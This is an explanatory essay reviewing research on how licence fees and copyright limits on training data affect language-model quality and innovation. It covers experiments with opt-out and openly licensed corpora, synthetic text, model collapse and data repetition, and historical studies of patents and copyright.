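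As a thought experiment, a price of $1,600 per million tokens still shows what a strict ruling could do. At that price, 15 trillion tokens would cost $24 billion, more than two years of computing for the company with the $10 billion budget. No developer would pay that for ordinary web pages, which by the scaling law are worth a few dollars per million tokens. Developers would drop most of the pages instead, so the price would amount to a ban on most text.

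Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties as an alternative to paying such sums in advance.

### Who pays a royalty

Under a royalty on sales, a developer owes the same percentage of its revenue whether it trains on one book or a million. Unlike a price per token, the royalty adds nothing to the cost of training on more text, so it doesn't change the best balance between model size and amount of text. It does affect what customers pay and how much the developer earns from a better model.

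Peukert concludes that users pay most of the royalty. In the study's model, a royalty at rate s multiplies the price of AI services by 1/(1 − κs), if their quality stays the same. The number κ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when AI companies compete harder, because competition leaves them with thin margins and little choice but to pass the royalty on. A 10 percent royalty raises prices by 9.9 percent when κ is 0.9, but by only 5.3 percent when κ is 0.5, since the companies then absorb more of the cost.

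Peukert favours a statutory licence, under which licensing is mandatory and a public authority sets the rate. In a simulation, creators receive $2.2 billion a year, which just covers the cost of the extra work they produce. AI companies keep $2.3 billion, and users get $96.7 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. If creators and companies instead negotiate with equal bargaining power, creators receive $32.2 billion. Users are then nearly $42 billion worse off than under the statutory licence, while AI companies lose only about $1 billion. Peukert presents these amounts as illustrations, not forecasts.

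The simulation can't show whether a royalty would slow AI down, because it takes improvements in algorithms as given. Peukert expects the statutory licence to remain the best option unless royalties discourage innovation very strongly. But creators in the simulation receive almost as much as the AI companies keep, and a company that gives up nearly half its sales might well spend less on research.

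If developers use text without paying for it, creators may produce less of it later. Peukert reviews four studies of stock photo platforms in which creators' output fell by roughly 20 percent after a platform used their work for AI or began accepting AI images. Strong property rights might not solve this problem. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, show in theory that a dominant AI company can hold its payments below the level that would encourage enough good new work. The shortfall is worst for the most original creators, because the company prefers representative material. They propose an intermediary that would bargain for creators as a group. This would raise the data bill now but could give developers better text later.

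Paying creators can also leave AI exactly as good as before. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform such as Shutterstock, which sells creators' pictures alongside images from an AI system trained on those pictures. The AI's quality is a base level plus a contribution from each creator whose work the platform uses. If the base is 0.6 and two creators contribute 0.4 and 0.2, the quality is 1.2, and it falls to 1.0 if the second creator leaves.

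If the platform doesn't pay creators for training data, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales, or she would leave and take her pictures with her. If it must share its AI revenue, she can earn enough from her data alone to stay. The platform then raises the price of human-made pictures, and she loses all her customers but still supplies training data. Because both creators contribute data under either rule, the AI's quality is 1.2 in each case, and Luo and colleagues find that its price is also the same. Creators gain from the payments, while consumers and the platform lose.

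This result shows that compensation need not slow AI, but the result depends on how the payment works. The platform pays a share of revenue to two creators it already deals with, so it doesn't have to find millions of owners or pay for each token. It also doesn't choose how much to spend on computing or research. Unlike the platform, a developer that pays for each work can save money by training on less.

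## How well developers can do without licensed text

A developer that avoids licensed text has to replace it or accept a worse model. It can use only websites that allow crawling, switch to openly licensed text, have a model write new text, or train several times on the text it already has. Researchers have tried all of these, usually by training models that differ only in their data and comparing them on the same tests.

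### Obeying crawler opt-outs

The mildest restriction is to follow robots.txt files, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects model performance. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages chosen for their educational value, and removed every page that the main AI crawlers were not allowed to collect as of January 2025, which reduced the number of tokens by 8 percent. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version. On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained on the unfiltered version averaged 42.5 percent and the model trained on the filtered version averaged 42.8 percent.

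That small gain is almost certainly noise. It comes entirely from Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. Guessing scores 50 percent on that test. On the other nine tests, the model that respected opt-outs averaged 41.1 percent and the other model averaged 41.4.

Fan and colleagues also tried removing 1,158 news publishers, which cut another 4 percent of the tokens. The model's average score was 42.6, and it did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time. They attribute this to other websites republishing the news. In the full collection, 0.354 percent of documents shared a long passage with a New York Times article, and respecting opt-outs only reduced this to 0.267 percent, leaving about three quarters of the overlap. Training on these copies helps the model but doesn't solve the developer's legal problem,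 because a blog that copies a Times article can't give permission to train on it.

Adding text from blocked medical sites improved a model's scores, while blocked news, maths and science sites made no consistent difference. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on questions from biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on claims about science and public health from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. The medical sites hardly helped in a much shorter training run, so a model may need a lot of general training before it can benefit from specialist text.

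The medical result is a poor guide to the effect of licence fees, because a blocked website may hold text that developers can get free elsewhere. One of the nine medical sites, BioMed Central, publishes research papers under open licences, and many of them are available from public archives. The general result, by contrast, may understate the effect of losing text. Both models were trained on only 100 billion tokens from a collection of more than a trillion, so the experiment tested a slightly different mix of text rather than a shortage.

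### Openly licensed text

Requiring permission in advance is much stricter than letting owners opt out, and would exclude almost all images. *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-5B were clearly licensed for unrestricted use, and that keeping only images with suitable licences also made the collection severely unrepresentative.

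Text is easier to get because governments, scientists and programmers give a lot of it away. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, including court decisions, patents, research papers, computer code, parliamentary debates and American books published before 1929. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose, so they left out work that is free only for non-commercial use.

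Checking those licences took a lot of work. People often repost other people's writing under an open licence they have no right to grant, so Kandpal and colleagues excluded several well-known collections. They checked the thousand largest web domains by hand. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels and transcribed over 470,000 hours of speech.

They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat models with similar training budgets, such as Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was far ahead at coding and strong on academic questions. It did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, such as what someone halfway through a household task is likely to do next. Models learn this partly from personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages, which rarely carry an open licence.

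These comparisons make openly licensed text look slightly better than it is, because Kandpal and colleagues could use better methods of selecting and cleaning data than the developers of the rival models, which came out in 2023 and 2024. When they trained smaller models in the same way on different collections, FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, gave the best results on most tests, though the openly licensed text did better on the academic ones.

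A larger controlled comparison was less favourable to the Comma text. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each of nine collections. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 57 percent on eleven tests, while the one trained on the Comma text averaged 50 percent. That gap is large at this scale, since training the FineWeb-Edu model on more than three times as many tokens raised its score by only about 3 points.

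Openly licensed text is also in short supply. To train the second Comma model on 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues went through the same mixture twice, using some sources 16 times. The model performed about as well as models trained on 2 trillion tokens of unlicensed text, such as Llama 2. But on most tests it scored lower than Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3 also used about 18 times the training compute and newer methods, so this comparison can't show how much of its lead came from more text.

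### Text that models write

Kandpal and colleagues left out everything written by language models, because it isn't clear that anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. Developers willing to use such output have two main ways to make it.

The first method is rewriting. The developer asks a model to turn a page written by a person, such as a rambling forum post about fractions, into a clear lesson or a set of questions and answers. A program removes garbled or repetitive results, and the developer adds the rest to the training data. The model rewords facts from the original page. One page can produce several versions, which gives the next model more chances to learn the same fact.

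The second is generation, which needs much less human text. The developer gives a model a few sample problems and asks for new ones of the same kind, with worked solutions. If a program can check the answers, the developer keeps only the correct solutions. A method called Magpie needs no sample problems. The developer gives a chatbot only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the chatbot writes a plausible question and answers it.

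*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) used both methods to extend a collection of mostly openly licensed text to 211 billion tokens. It allowed generated data only from models released under a permissive licence, and only when the starting material was also free to use. The table compares models of the same kind, each with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on this collection and three others. Common Corpus is also openly licensed. Scores are percentages, measured after 300 billion tokens of training, or 1 trillion for the FineWeb-Edu maths score.

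| Training text | Average of 11 tests | Average without two tests | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (web pages, mixed licences) | 57 | 64 | 3 |
| MixtureVitae (open text plus generated text) | 56 | 59 | 53 |
| Comma (open text only) | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Common Corpus (open text only) | 47 | 53 | 2 |

MixtureVitae nearly matches FineWeb-Edu over all eleven tests. But Nezhurina and colleagues point out that almost all of its gain came from two tests, one of academic knowledge and one of common sense, where training on questions and answers helps a lot. The third column leaves those two out, and there FineWeb-Edu leads by 5 points. Other unlicensed collections did better still, so generated text closed much of the gap but not all.

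In maths, the generated text did far more than replace the missing text. The MixtureVitae model solved 53 percent of the school maths problems, while SmolLM2, a model of the same size trained on 11 trillion tokens, solved 31 percent. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues trained more models on 100 billion tokens each. Removing the maths and instruction data cut the score from 47 to 3 percent, while removing the web pages cut it only to 41 percent.

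Part of this gain comes from training on problems similar to those in the test. The training data included the practice problems published with the maths test, along with many generated problems of the same type. Nguyen and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped with the training data and got similar scores, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. But a model trained on many similar problems will do better on this kind of test than on unfamiliar maths.

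The bigger problem with treating MixtureVitae as a substitute for licensed text is that the models that wrote its lessons and exercises had themselves learned from huge amounts of unlicensed text. A permissive licence on a model covers the use of the model, not the text its developer trained it on. The experiment therefore shows what a developer can do today with existing models, but not how good generated text would be if every developer had paid for its text from the beginning.

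A licence requirement in 2018 might have kept developers from ever building models good enough to write textbooks. Those models now exist and can keep producing training text for their successors, unless a court orders them destroyed or rules that their output also infringes copyright.

MixtureVitae, a collection designed to avoid copyright disputes, also carries some legal risk. Nguyen and colleagues rely partly on a fair use argument to include government websites that have no explicit licence, so a broad ruling against fair use could affect the collection. However, governments rarely sue people for copying their public notices.

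### Whether models get worse by learning from models

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a widely cited warning about generated text, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on that dataset. They repeated this for several generations, and the models got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

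When a model is trained on text generated by an earlier model, rare facts are the first to be lost. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual disease, and a model generates a thousand sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If none does, the next model can't learn about the disease or pass it on. Errors also build up, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes and adds its own.

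Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that real developers don't throw away their old data. In the simple statistical model they analysed, replacing all the data each generation makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten generations. Adding each generation's output to all the earlier data limits the error to about 1.64 times its first value. The team found the same pattern in small language models. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that the damage was much smaller when they kept 10 percent of the original text.

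Developers can also avoid collapse by bringing in information from outside the model. For example, they can have a model rewrite human-written pages, or they can run the code it generates and discard what fails. No comparable test can check a paragraph about an obscure illness or a small town's history.

These replies help a developer less if a data cost takes away the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the human text is kept, so their result applies best to a company that keeps its archive and adds to it. A company that has to delete its books and replace them with generated ones is closer to Shumailov's experiment. But it would still have trillions of words of open text, and it wouldn't repeat the process nine times without checking the results. Higher licence fees are therefore unlikely to cause collapse. They are more likely to make models gradually vaguer about subjects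 that only the missing text covered well.

### What pirated books add

Books are among the most expensive text to license. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tried to estimate how much books improve a model, without training any models themselves. They studied Books3, a set of about 195,000 pirated books compiled for AI training. They took 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3, and picked up to 100 short passages from each. They hid one name in each passage and asked several commercial models to supply it.

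Simply comparing books in Books3 with other books would be misleading, because the books in Books3 might also be more famous and easier to learn about elsewhere. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication. The books in Books3 are heavily concentrated in 2011 to 2020, apparently because of when the pirates were most active. If a book's year affects a model's score only by changing the book's chance of being in Books3, the jump in scores for books from those years measures the effect of having the full text.

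A book's inclusion in Books3 raised the share of names that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o got right by 2.8 and 2.3 percentage points. These are relative gains of roughly 23 and 21 percent, because the models averaged only about 11 or 12 percent correct. The relative gains were 7 to 9 percent for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model, and Jia and Nagaraj found none for the smallest Llama. The effect was larger for little-known books than for popular ones, presumably because reviews, summaries and quotations can stand in for a famous book.

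With this method, a book from 2022 could score lower than one from 2015 just because people had less time to discuss it before developers collected their training data. Jia and Nagaraj adjust for the number of reader reviews and still find an effect.

Matthew Sag, the law professor who considers training fair use, makes a more serious objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*. Other researchers had already used the same test to detect memorisation, and he doesn't think relabelling it makes it a test of performance. Supplying a missing name from a novel has little to do with summarising a contract, following instructions or reasoning about a new problem. He thinks we learn "almost nothing" from the score about how useful a model is.

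Sag is right about general ability, and Jia and Nagaraj call their measure narrow. Their paper does not show that losing Books3 would make a developer's model a fifth worse at anything customers care about. But it is good evidence about specific knowledge. If a fact appears in only one obscure book, other text cannot supply it. This hardly matters for most novels, but it could matter for a specialist manual.

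### Reading the same text again

A developer can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) with about 400 training runs and models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on an equal total amount of fresh text. After that, each additional pass helped less.

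They summarised the results in a formula. If a developer has U tokens of distinct text and reads them once and then R more times, the text is worth

D′ = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

tokens of fresh text. The constant 15.4 comes from their experiments, and it sets how quickly the benefit fades.

| Passes through the text | Worth this many passes of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
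| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Suppose a developer can legally use 2 trillion tokens but wants to train on 36 trillion, the number used to train Qwen3. It would need 18 passes through its text, which by this formula would be equivalent to 22.6 trillion fresh tokens. Under the corrected scaling law from the previous section, the part of the error due to limited text would be about 19 percent higher after 18 passes than with 36 trillion fresh tokens, and nearly three times as high after a single pass.

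So repetition could in principle make up for most of a shortage in quantity. But the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the 2 trillion tokens are as good and as varied as the missing 34 trillion, which the Comma results contradict. It also omits a further penalty that Muennighoff and colleagues found for models that are very large relative to their training text. The developer also still has to pay for the computing on every pass.

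In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how far a developer could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. They used only 200 million tokens, about as much as 2,000 books. With ordinary training, their models soon memorised the text. They delayed this by making the penalty on large parameter values 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, so that the models' individual mistakes partly cancelled out.

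"Pre-training under Infinite Compute" estimates that, with unlimited computing, its best method would match the standard approach using about a fifth of the text. Compressing a group of models into a single one an eighth of the size kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging the group's predictions. In 2026 the research company Q Labs reported a tenfold saving in text when training on 100 million tokens, using a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total.

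This is the most direct evidence that computing can replace text, as people expect when they say data costs will only redirect AI. However, it comes from tiny datasets. Qwen3 was trained on about 180,000 times as many tokens as Kim and colleagues used. Their fitted formula predicts that the saving would continue with more data, but nobody has published a test near the scale of a leading commercial model.

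A company with plenty of licensed text could use the same techniques, so they don't necessarily help a company without it catch up. They help the company without licensed text more only if the other already has so much that using it better hardly matters. This is the condition Acemoglu identified: scarcity encourages invention only if the new method makes an extra unit of the scarce input less valuable.

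### Falling error at the largest developers

In November 2026 OpenAI published an unusually direct measure of progress, a record of how well its models predicted a fixed sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a better predictor, or compressor, of a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the record because he wants developers to use prediction error as a shared measure when they set safety limits.

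The error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for models going back to GPT-3.5, and found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

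*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation for the new pace. OpenAI reportedly struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research and extra computing all at once. If so, the new pace may not last, but even a brief jump of this size is large compared with the effects Fan and colleagues were looking for.

In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of prediction error in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The record also shows the error falling over time. Kaplan considers prediction error a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a safety limit on it.

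Better data may account for much of such progress, so text may still matter a good deal even as algorithms improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and algorithms by training small models with each year's published methods on each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the computing needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

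This result could support either side, because Patel and Han's comparison doesn't separate two improvements in the newer datasets. Their developers collected web pages more broadly and also found better ways to extract, select and clean them. If most of the gain came from better processing, developers could apply the same methods to openly licensed text and lose little. If it came from having more pages to choose from, a licence requirement would take away a major source of progress.

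The records from OpenAI and Anthropic can't settle this either, because neither company says which text went into which model. A fall in error might come from newly licensed archives, generated exercises, more computing power or a better algorithm. OpenAI also measured error on its own code, and developers can easily make and check new training material for code. A model could improve quickly on that measure without learning anything new about medicine or history.

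Prediction error also leaves out a large part of training. Kaplan notes that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining error but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability.

Website blocks, lawsuits and licence fees have all increased since 2023, yet leading models have improved faster in 2026 than before. So data costs at their present level have not stopped progress or come close to stopping it. They may still have slowed it somewhat, but nobody knows how good these models would be if all text had remained free.

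### From small test models to the largest ones

All the controlled experiments use models far smaller than the ones people worry about. The table compares their training compute with a run of 10^26 operations, roughly enough to train a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The multiples come from the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, except for Patel and Han, who report their compute directly.

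| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens read | A run of 10^26 operations is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, largest runs | Varied | Varied | 10,000,000 times |
| Fan and colleagues, main test | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 110,000 times |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, main comparison | 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 33,000 times |
| Kandpal and colleagues, larger run | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 1,200 times |

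Experiments with small models probably understate the value of licensed text. Openly licensed collections can supply most of the text a small model needs, but a leading model needs tens of trillions of tokens. Small models also remember less. Fan and colleagues warn that their models may be too small to absorb much of what the blocked sites contain, and Jia and Nagaraj found an effect of pirated books in the larger Llama model but found no effect in the smallest. Nezhurina and colleagues found that, among the ordinary web collections, the gaps between better and worse text widened as the models grew.

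But tests on small models can also understate how well the substitutes work. When Nezhurina and colleagues compared nine collections, MixtureVitae ranked eighth with models of 130 million parameters and fourth with models of 1.7 billion. A developer that tested only the smallest models would have rejected it. Larger models also write better exercises and make fewer mistakes when they rewrite a page, so the companies with the best models can probably make better substitutes than any academic group.

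For coding and school maths, the substitutes already work so well that a lack of licensed text would become a serious obstacle only if the results reversed completely at larger scale. For general knowledge, the experiments suggest a modest loss, which a rich developer could probably reduce further with repetition and rewriting. The greatest uncertainty is about specialised facts that appear in only a few protected sources. Small models barely learn such facts even when the text is in their training data, so experiments with small models could show no loss even if a leading model would lose a great deal.

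## Whether patents and copyright reduced innovation or changed its direction

Tests on small models show how much worse a model gets when its developer loses some text, but not what an industry does over the ten or twenty years after the law makes an input more expensive. Patents and copyright have made inputs more expensive for many inventors, scientists and artists, and economists have measured how these people responded.

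A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even people who came up with it independently, usually for up to 20 years. Copyright is narrower but lasts much longer. Both reward people for making new things but make it more expensive to build on existing ones. For an AI developer, other people's copyright in training text is almost entirely a cost.

### Countries without patent laws

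The best-known evidence that patent law can redirect invention comes from countries that had little or no patent law. Switzerland had none in the mid-nineteenth century, Denmark had hardly any, and the Netherlands abolished its system in 1869. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser 2003) compared inventions from these countries with those from the rest of northern Europe. Moser used the catalogues of two world's fairs, in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876, because countries without patent laws have no patents to count. National committees had chosen the exhibits for being new and useful, and had turned down more than two thirds of the applicants.

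Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of innovation. Switzerland, which had no patent laws, had the second-most exhibits per head at the 1851 world's fair, and exhibits from countries without patents won more than their share of medals. But countries without patents invented different things. A quarter of their exhibits in 1851 were scientific instruments, compared with at most a seventh in other countries, and they showed less machinery. After the Netherlands abolished patents, food processing rose from 11 to 37 percent of Dutch exhibits.

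Her explanation is that without patents, ambitious people move into trades where they can keep their inventions secret. Suppose an invention earns $100 a year until somebody copies it. A ten-year patent is then worth $1,000. If the inventor keeps the method secret instead, and rivals have a 5 percent chance of working it out each year, the expected earnings are 100/0.05, or $2,000. If rivals have a 50 percent chance, because they can buy the machine and take it apart, the expected earnings are only $200. Abolishing patents loses the second inventor $800, but the first loses nothing because secrecy was already worth more than a patent.

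Moser (2012) later found that 89 percent of Britain's exhibits in 1851 had no patent, even though Britain had a patent law. Most inventors weren't relying on patents, which helps to explain why the total changed so little.

Moser's comparison uses only 22 observations, each of one country in one year, and only four are of countries without patents. Donges and Selgert (2021) also counted world's fair exhibits and did find that the total rose significantly after the Prussian patent law was adopted in parts of Germany. They think the law increased competition and helped knowledge spread. Prussia was known for refusing most patent applications, so this looks like a case in which weaker rights produced more innovation.

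Evidence from the fairs is also an imperfect guide to the effects of charging for training data, because it mostly concerns patents as a reward for inventing. When the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, Dutch inventors lost that reward but could copy foreign machines for free. Having to pay for text raises an AI developer's input costs without removing its reward.

### The sewing-machine pool

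American sewing-machine makers faced a cost much more like a data licence. In 1856 a few companies that had been suing one another combined their patents in the Sewing Machine Combination, the first patent pool in US history. The pool covered the lockstitch, which links two threads inside the cloth. Companies outside the pool paid higher licence fees than its members and were more likely to end up in court.

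Many inventors turned to the chain stitch, which loops a thread through itself and can unravel when the thread breaks. Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent pools and innovation in substitute technologies*, found that innovation in this inferior technology increased substantially, which they attribute to the unequal fees and the risk of lawsuits.

Evidence from the industry as a whole counts against the view that costs only redirect effort. An earlier paper, *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser 2009), measured progress by the number of stitches a machine could sew per minute, which doesn't depend on patents. Innovation slowed as soon as the companies formed the pool, both for members and for outsiders, and recovered only after the pool dissolved in 1877. This is a single industry, and the Civil War fell in the middle of the period, so the pool may not be the only cause of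 the slowdown. Still, innovation was redirected and reduced at the same time: progress slowed across the industry while inventors spent about two decades improving a stitch worse than the lockstitch, which most household machines still sew today.

### A private database of human genes

The closest parallel to a training-data licence is a database that Celera sold in the early 2000s. The publicly funded Human Genome Project was posting each piece of human DNA online within 24 hours of sequencing it. Celera was sequencing the same genome, and its draft, published in February 2001, included 1,682 genes that the public project hadn't yet sequenced. The public project released the last of them in 2003.

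In the meantime Celera controlled the data by contract. Anyone could view it for free after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for the database, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. A company that wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a further licence. The buyers knew the data would be free within two years, but Craig Venter, who led Celera, said they "didn't want to wait for it".

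Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared what scientists did with Celera's genes and with other genes first sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Some evidence of a link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Strong evidence of such a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

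These gaps exaggerate the effect of the contracts. The public project had targeted medically promising genes early, so the genes left for Celera were less interesting on average. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the reductions were between 20 and 30 percent for most outcomes.

She also ran a cleaner test, comparing the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the other 635, which it released in 2003. The two groups had looked equally promising beforehand. Publications on each group increased in the year it became free, and the yearly numbers soon converged. Through 2009, however, scientists still knew less about what the genes released in 2003 do, by an amount consistent with the permanent loss of one year of research.

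Williams can't show whether science as a whole lost anything. Suppose that without the contracts, scientists would have done 100 studies on Celera's genes and 100 on a similar group. If the contracts prevent 26 of the studies on Celera's genes, the count is 74 against 100, a gap of 26 percent. If scientists instead move 15 studies from Celera's genes to the other group, the count is 85 against 115, which is also a gap of 26 percent, but the total is still 200. Williams raises this possibility and cites surveys in which biologists said they changed projects when they couldn't get data or materials. Switching still causes a loss if the abandoned project was the better one.

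A study of AI would have the same problem. If researchers found that developers used far fewer newspaper articles after the lawsuits began, they could infer very little from that about how capable the developers' models were.

Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the genome. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 and moved its target to 2003 after Celera entered the race. If Celera entered because it hoped to sell access, the whole genome might have taken longer without the restrictions on 1,682 genes. Licence fees for training data could help in a similar way if they paid for text or measurements that nobody would otherwise produce.

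### Engineered mice

Patents controlled by DuPont also restricted research with laboratory mice. They covered Onco mice, which are engineered to develop cancer, and Cre-lox, a method for switching off a gene in chosen tissues. Academics had to buy expensive licences and report on their research every year, and DuPont claimed rights over their later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, persuaded DuPont to drop nearly all of these terms for academics. After that, they only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse.

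Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, treated the agreements as an experiment. Scientists who create a new strain of mouse publish an article about it, which later users cite. The final version of the study covers 2,171 mice, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). About a tenth of the strains in the earlier draft were Cre-lox or Onco mice. Most of the others were made with the "knock-out" method, which the agreements didn't affect.

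Citations to the newly accessible mice rose relative to citations to other mice. Williams, citing an early draft, puts the increase at 20 to 40 percent. Most of the new citations came from scientists and institutions that had never cited that particular mouse before. They published in a wider range of journals, on subjects nobody had previously studied with it.

The type of research that grew also depended on what DuPont had restricted. Few scientists had been able to get Cre-lox mice, and basic research grew when access opened. Onco mice had been available, but users needed separate licences to move towards practical applications, and it was applied research that grew.

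An access fee most deters newcomers with odd ideas, because they have to pay before finding out whether an idea is any good, while a laboratory that already has a licence and a productive line of work loses little by carrying on. In this case the patents both reduced the amount of research and narrowed its range. The main reason for having the patents was to encourage scientists to create new mice, but opening access didn't seem to discourage them from doing so.

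### Why court rulings and gene patents gave different answers

In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman looked beyond mice and genes to patents of all kinds. They studied more than 1,300 rulings by the US appeals court that hears patent cases. The court assigns three judges to each case at random, and some judges are more likely than others to strike down a patent. Chance can therefore lead the court to uphold one patent and strike down a similar one, which helps separate the effect of losing a patent from the quality of the invention.

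Galasso and Schankerman found that losing the patent raised later citations to the invention by about 50 percent on average. The increase was concentrated in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, with no significant effect in drugs, chemicals, or mechanical engineering. It came mainly from small firms building on large firms' patents. The researchers' explanation is that licensing usually works but fails when one product needs many patents with scattered owners, or when a small firm has to bargain with a large one.

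Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) criticizes earlier work in this field for measuring only intermediate steps, especially citations. This criticism is fair for the mouse study and the court study, but less fair for Williams, who also counted diagnostic tests available to patients.

Bhaven Sampat and Williams then studied patents on human genes in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in applications that the patent office rejected. They also used the fact that an application's chances depend partly on how lenient its examiner is. With both methods, they found that gene patents had no important effect on later research or products. The Celera study also looked at human genes and counted scientific papers and diagnostic tests, but its results were very different.

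A likely reason is that Celera's contract restricted access to the data, while patents did not. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, so a scientist could read a patented gene's sequence and start work. University scientists also rarely check for patents or get sued over them. But nobody could use Celera's database without agreeing to its terms, and even people the terms weren't aimed at were afraid of them. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

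Training data on an open web page is like a patented gene, since a developer can copy it first and argue about the law later, as most developers did. An archive behind a working technical barrier is more like Celera's database. On this evidence, barriers and contracts should reduce the use of text more than copyright alone does. The comparison with patented genes is limited, though, because rights holders have much more to gain from suing OpenAI than from suing a university biologist.

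### Books, magazines and samples

Copyright studies are rarer, but one comes close to an experiment on the price of text. In 1943 the US government let American publishers reprint German science books without permission from the copyright owners, who were wartime enemies. The price of a standard organic chemistry handbook fell from $2,000 to $400. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2021), Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser compared citations to these books with citations to Swiss ones, which American publishers couldn't reprint because Switzerland was neutral.

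Citations to the German books rose sharply, and each 10 percent cut in a book's price was associated with 43 percent more citations. The cheaper books reached libraries at less wealthy universities, and much of the new research came from places that hadn't had the books before. For AI, this suggests that data licensing costs have a large effect on small developers and university researchers. The leading companies are like the wealthy universities, which already owned the expensive edition.

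In *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?* (2018), Abhishek Nagaraj studied how Wikipedia's editors used back issues of *Baseball Digest* that Google had scanned and put online. Anyone could read all the issues, but only those from before 1964 were out of copyright. The editors drew more on these older issues, and copyright reduced traffic to the affected pages by about 20 percent.

Almost all of the difference came from pictures, which editors cannot reword. Copyright did little to stop facts from spreading, because an editor can put a player's batting record into new words. Copyright hurt the pages on obscure players most, which is in line with Jia and Nagaraj's later finding that pirated books help models most with little-known titles.

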